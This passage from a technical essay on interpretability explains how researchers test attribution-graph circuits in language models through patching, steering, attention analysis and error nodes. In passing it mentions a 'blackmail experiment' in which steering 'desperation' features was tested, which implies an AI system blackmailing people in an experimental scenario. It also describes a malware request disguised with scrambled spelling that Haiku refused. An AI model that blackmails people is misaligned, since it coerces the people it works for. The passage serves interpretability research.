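The model computes normally after the range, except that the researchers keep the attention patterns fixed. In the example, deleting the feature (*M* = 0) in layers 8 and 9 now removes exactly 2.

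Iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range after each change, so it includes their responses to it. But it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations, and the errors can accumulate. The change also spreads to more features, which makes it harder to test a particular connection. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking their graphs.

The drawback of constrained patching is that the result depends on where the layer range ends. In the acronym prompt, the features for "Analytics" promote "DAG" mainly through "say" features in layer 13 and later. If the range covers those layers, their outputs can't respond to the change, so the effect on "DAG" should shrink.

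Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect. This makes a positive result easier to get, so a researcher who chooses a range this way should try the same ranges on the look-alike.

### Why the first link is almost guaranteed

Suppose that a source feature has an activation of 3 and a virtual weight of 1.0 to a target. If the patch covers all the layers between them, and we leave aside attention and rescaling, then

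change in the target's input = (*M* − 1) × *a* × *V*

Deleting the source lowers the target's input by 3.0, and reversing it (*M* = −1) lowers the input by 6.0. These drops follow from the same calculation that produced the virtual weight, so confirming them adds almost no evidence. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments confirm direct connections almost automatically.

The informative result of inhibiting a feature is the effect beyond the features it directly connects to. Suppose the storm feature excites "say surge", which in turn promotes the word "surge". Inhibiting the storm feature will lower the input to "say surge" more or less automatically, but it may not make the word "surge" less likely, because "say surge" could be mislabelled or other features could compensate. Similarly, one would expect inhibiting Feature A to lower the input to the hex features on its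 list, but the change of answer on the hex prompt was not guaranteed.

Checking the listed features can still reveal that a target was inactive on the prompt, but it is more useful to also check features one step further downstream. In the acronym circuit, for example, the features for "Digital" and "Analytics" excite features for their initial letters, which then excite a "say DA_" group. Reversing either word's features affected that group, as expected from the circuit.

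Checking features that should not change is also useful. On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a comparatively small effect on the other. This supports the graph's two separate paths, because if one group worked mainly through the other, suppressing the first should have changed the second considerably.

### How far the predictions hold

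Ameisen and colleagues tested more systematically whether their graphs predict effects on later features. For 20 prompts, they deleted each feature in the graph, patching from the feature's own layer to two layers later, and recorded how much each later feature's activation changed relative to its original value. They then compared this change with the deleted feature's influence on the later one, counting paths of any length through the graph.

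The Spearman rank correlation between influence and effect was 0.72, so influence accounts for about half of the variation in the effect ranks (0.72² ≈ 0.52). In the plotted examples, relatively few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

The agreement is fairly good, but some of it is probably automatic, since the pairs include direct connections just beyond the patched layers. The comparison also ignores signs, so a feature that rose when it should have fallen could still count as a success. The influence scores come from a graph of the same prompt. TWERA scores average over other texts, so they would presumably predict these changes less well.

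The experiment that perturbed both the replacement model and the original gives a broader measure. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed and added the CLT's reconstruction errors back in, so the two models matched exactly before the perturbation.

One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the predicted and real effects was about 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.8, 36% of the real effect's squared length lies outside the predicted direction (1 − 0.8²), and at 0.6, 64% does. The agreement worsened over further layers, and the predicted size became much less accurate than the predicted direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size is wrong because the replacement model doesn't recompute the rescaling of the residual stream.

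It therefore seems reasonable to trust predictions about which features will rise or fall within a few layers, but not about exactly how much features will change many layers later. This is a problem for middle-layer features, whose effects must pass through many layers to reach the output. Ameisen and colleagues' own case studies mostly came out as predicted, but these were easier tests because the researchers usually steered several features together and checked only the direction of the effect.

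### When the output doesn't change

If inhibiting a feature has no effect on the answer, the researcher may have misread its profile. But the profile could also be right.

Other features may have the same effect as the one being tested. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe an example in Gemma-2 2B in their review of several research groups' replications of attribution graphs. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas excite "say Austin" features, but there are also direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Deleting a Texas feature might leave the answer unchanged because these paths still promote "Austin".

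Inhibiting a group of features can reveal an effect on the answer that inhibiting a single feature misses. Suppose "Austin" has a logit of 12, the next-best answer has a logit of 8, and three features each contribute 2 to the "Austin" logit. Deleting one feature lowers the "Austin" logit to 10 and leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting all three lowers it to 6 and changes the answer.

The model may also correct for the change, for example if inactive features become active and restore part of what the researcher removed. *Finding Features in Transformers* cites Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), who found that models suppress a change more strongly the more layers there are between the change and the measurement. A null result for an early feature is therefore weaker evidence than one for a late feature.

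Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, observed what may be a similar effect among attention heads. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating a name, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally take over when earlier ones stop attending to the name. If an intervention works only when the rest of the model can't adjust, the feature probably contributes to the answer, but other parts of the model can make up for its loss.

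The downstream feature may also have been below its threshold from the start, like the "hex digits" feature in the invented green example. This isn't evidence against the connection. An effect can also be hard to see when the target is far above its threshold, because the target may remain strongly active after losing some of its input.

Finally, the steering may be too weak. In the acronym circuit, inhibiting "say _A" at a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the output, but at −5 the effect was clear. Ameisen and colleagues say the effect at −1 was minor because the "say _A" group contains only one feature, whereas "say D_" contains six, and because "say _A" affects the output indirectly, through the "say DA_" group.

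They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation, rather than to zero, to change the output meaningfully. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanism, even when the features have the expected roles. A null result at a single multiple is therefore weak evidence against the inferred role, and plotting the effect over a range of multiples is better.

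### When the prediction succeeds for the wrong reason

A change that appears only when the feature's activation is multiplied by −5 is harder to interpret than one that appears at −1. If the original activation is 3, a factor of −5 sets it to −15, although the activation is never negative in an ordinary run.

Suppose the storm feature has an interference weight of −0.2 to an unrelated feature that suppresses the word "surge". The unrelated feature has a threshold of 1, and its other inputs are zero.

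| Steering factor | Storm feature's activation | Input to the unrelated feature | Is it active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no steering) | 3 | −0.6 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| −1 | −3 | 0.6 | no |
| −5 | −15 | 3 | yes |

At −5, the unrelated feature makes "surge" less likely, as the researcher predicted, even if the connections on the list contribute nothing.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study this problem more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They tested three common kinds of intervention, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and all three moved the model's activity away from its natural distribution. They also note that some experiments have multiplied feature values by up to 15.

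Such a shift can happen even when every individual value is normal. For example, if a model's natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

Grant and colleagues stress that shifting a model's activations isn't always harmful, because the shift has no effect on what later layers compute if they ignore its direction. But they show in small synthetic networks that an intervention can activate a hidden pathway that produces exactly the behaviour the researcher expected. It can also cause changes that go unnoticed until the model receives a different input. They don't establish how often either problem occurs in language models, but their results are a good reason to be cautious about extreme steering.

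A positive result is more convincing if the effect starts at moderate strengths and grows steadily. The researcher should also steer the look-alike equally strongly and check whether features not on the list become active. In the blackmail experiment, steering the other desperation candidates had no effect, which is a useful control, but the text of Anthropic's note doesn't give the steering strength for each one.

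Even mild steering can seem to confirm a circuit that leaves out a step. The toy model in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* computes whether both *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on this model reconstructed all the outputs perfectly but had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features mapped the four inputs directly to the final answer.

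Removing the first layer's output would change the answer in both the real circuit and the CLT's shortcut, so it wouldn't distinguish them. A better test is to stop the second layer from reading that output. If the CLT's circuit were right, the answer would stay the same, but in the real model it changes.

The same researchers found a possible case of this in Gemma-2-2B, on a passage of the MIT software licence that the model completes with "sell". Per-layer transcoders had features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. Steering these features at a modest factor of −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no equivalent features in the CLT, but they acknowledge that the CLT could still be right, because nobody knows the model's true circuit.

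### Effects through attention

A feature can affect the output by changing where the model attends. A list of virtual weights leaves out this effect, and so does an intervention that holds the attention patterns fixed. Comparing that intervention with one that lets the patterns change would give a rough idea of how much this effect matters.

On some prompts, attention is the main part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" by induction, in which a model repeats what followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. In Ameisen and colleagues' original graph, features for "Sally" connect directly to the output "Sally". That is correct but unhelpful, because the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to that name.

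Kamath and colleagues address this by breaking down the attention score, which determines how strongly a head attends from one position to another. Leaving out constants and reconstruction errors, the score is the sum over all pairs of features of

*aᵢ* × *bⱼ* × (*dᵢ* · *Wdⱼ*)

Here *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are the activations of two features, the first at the position the head attends from and the second at the position it attends to. Their decoder vectors are *dᵢ* and *dⱼ*, and *W* is a fixed matrix for that head. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the factor computed from *dᵢ*, *W* and *dⱼ* is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the attention score. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing. A downstream profile has a single score for each target, so it can't represent an effect that depends on a partner feature at another position.

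In the Aunt Sally prompt, part of the score came from features on the token "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features only from the calculation of where the chosen heads attend, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. When Haiku answers B to a question about what year World War II ended, the original graph mainly connects the earlier "B" to the output. Kamath and colleagues found that certain heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features, which are active on 1945. They tested this by weakening these features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the experiments support the mechanism.

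Attention can also determine which downstream features a source feature excites. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and features on the word "banana" feed into a feature for plausible properties. When the question is whether a banana is red, broadly similar banana features feed into a feature for discordant statements. The main difference is which attention heads carry the signal. Increasing a "red" feature and lowering a "yellow" one, only where they affect these heads, was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

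These effects are hard to add to a downstream profile. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders in every layer, so connections through the MLP blocks are no longer fixed. Their method explains a head's score for each position, but it doesn't automatically explain why one position scores higher than the others. The number of possible feature pairs also grows with the square of the number of features.

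The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has built a version of circuit tracing that represents attention with its own sparse features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model. Selecting an attention feature shows the pairs of features that contributed most to where it attends. This should make attention effects easier to find on a given prompt, but a general downstream profile would still need to summarise them over many texts.

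### Suppressed features and missing activity

A feature may also matter because it suppresses another, as features for known names suppress "can't answer" features. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, so they omit suppressed ones, and TWERA handles this inhibition poorly.

Deleting a feature can reveal which other features it was suppressing. For example, deleting a feature for known names may switch on a "can't answer" feature. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that a single deletion would activate.

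Testing the inference involves recording which features become active after an intervention, as well as which ones become less active. The inhibited feature may have been suppressing a newly active feature, or the new activity may be part of the model's self-correction. Suppression is more likely if the inhibited feature has a clearly negative virtual weight to the newly active one.

The remaining gap is activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5% for Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for their 18-layer model, and 21.7% for a CLT with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even with the smaller error, the 18-layer replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model on only about half of a set of varied prompts.

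Attribution graphs use error nodes to represent the activity that their features don't capture. These nodes have no incoming connections, so a researcher can't trace their causes. *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?* points out that they also have no labels and are not sparse.

Error nodes sometimes hide almost the entire circuit. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues report that many graphs have too many error nodes for them to trace the important circuits.

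An intervention on the original model includes effects that pass through MLP activity the transcoders don't reproduce, but the downstream profile omits these effects. If the output changes but no downstream feature does, that activity may be the cause. A researcher can check by comparing the actual change in each later MLP block's output with the change that the transcoder's features reproduce.
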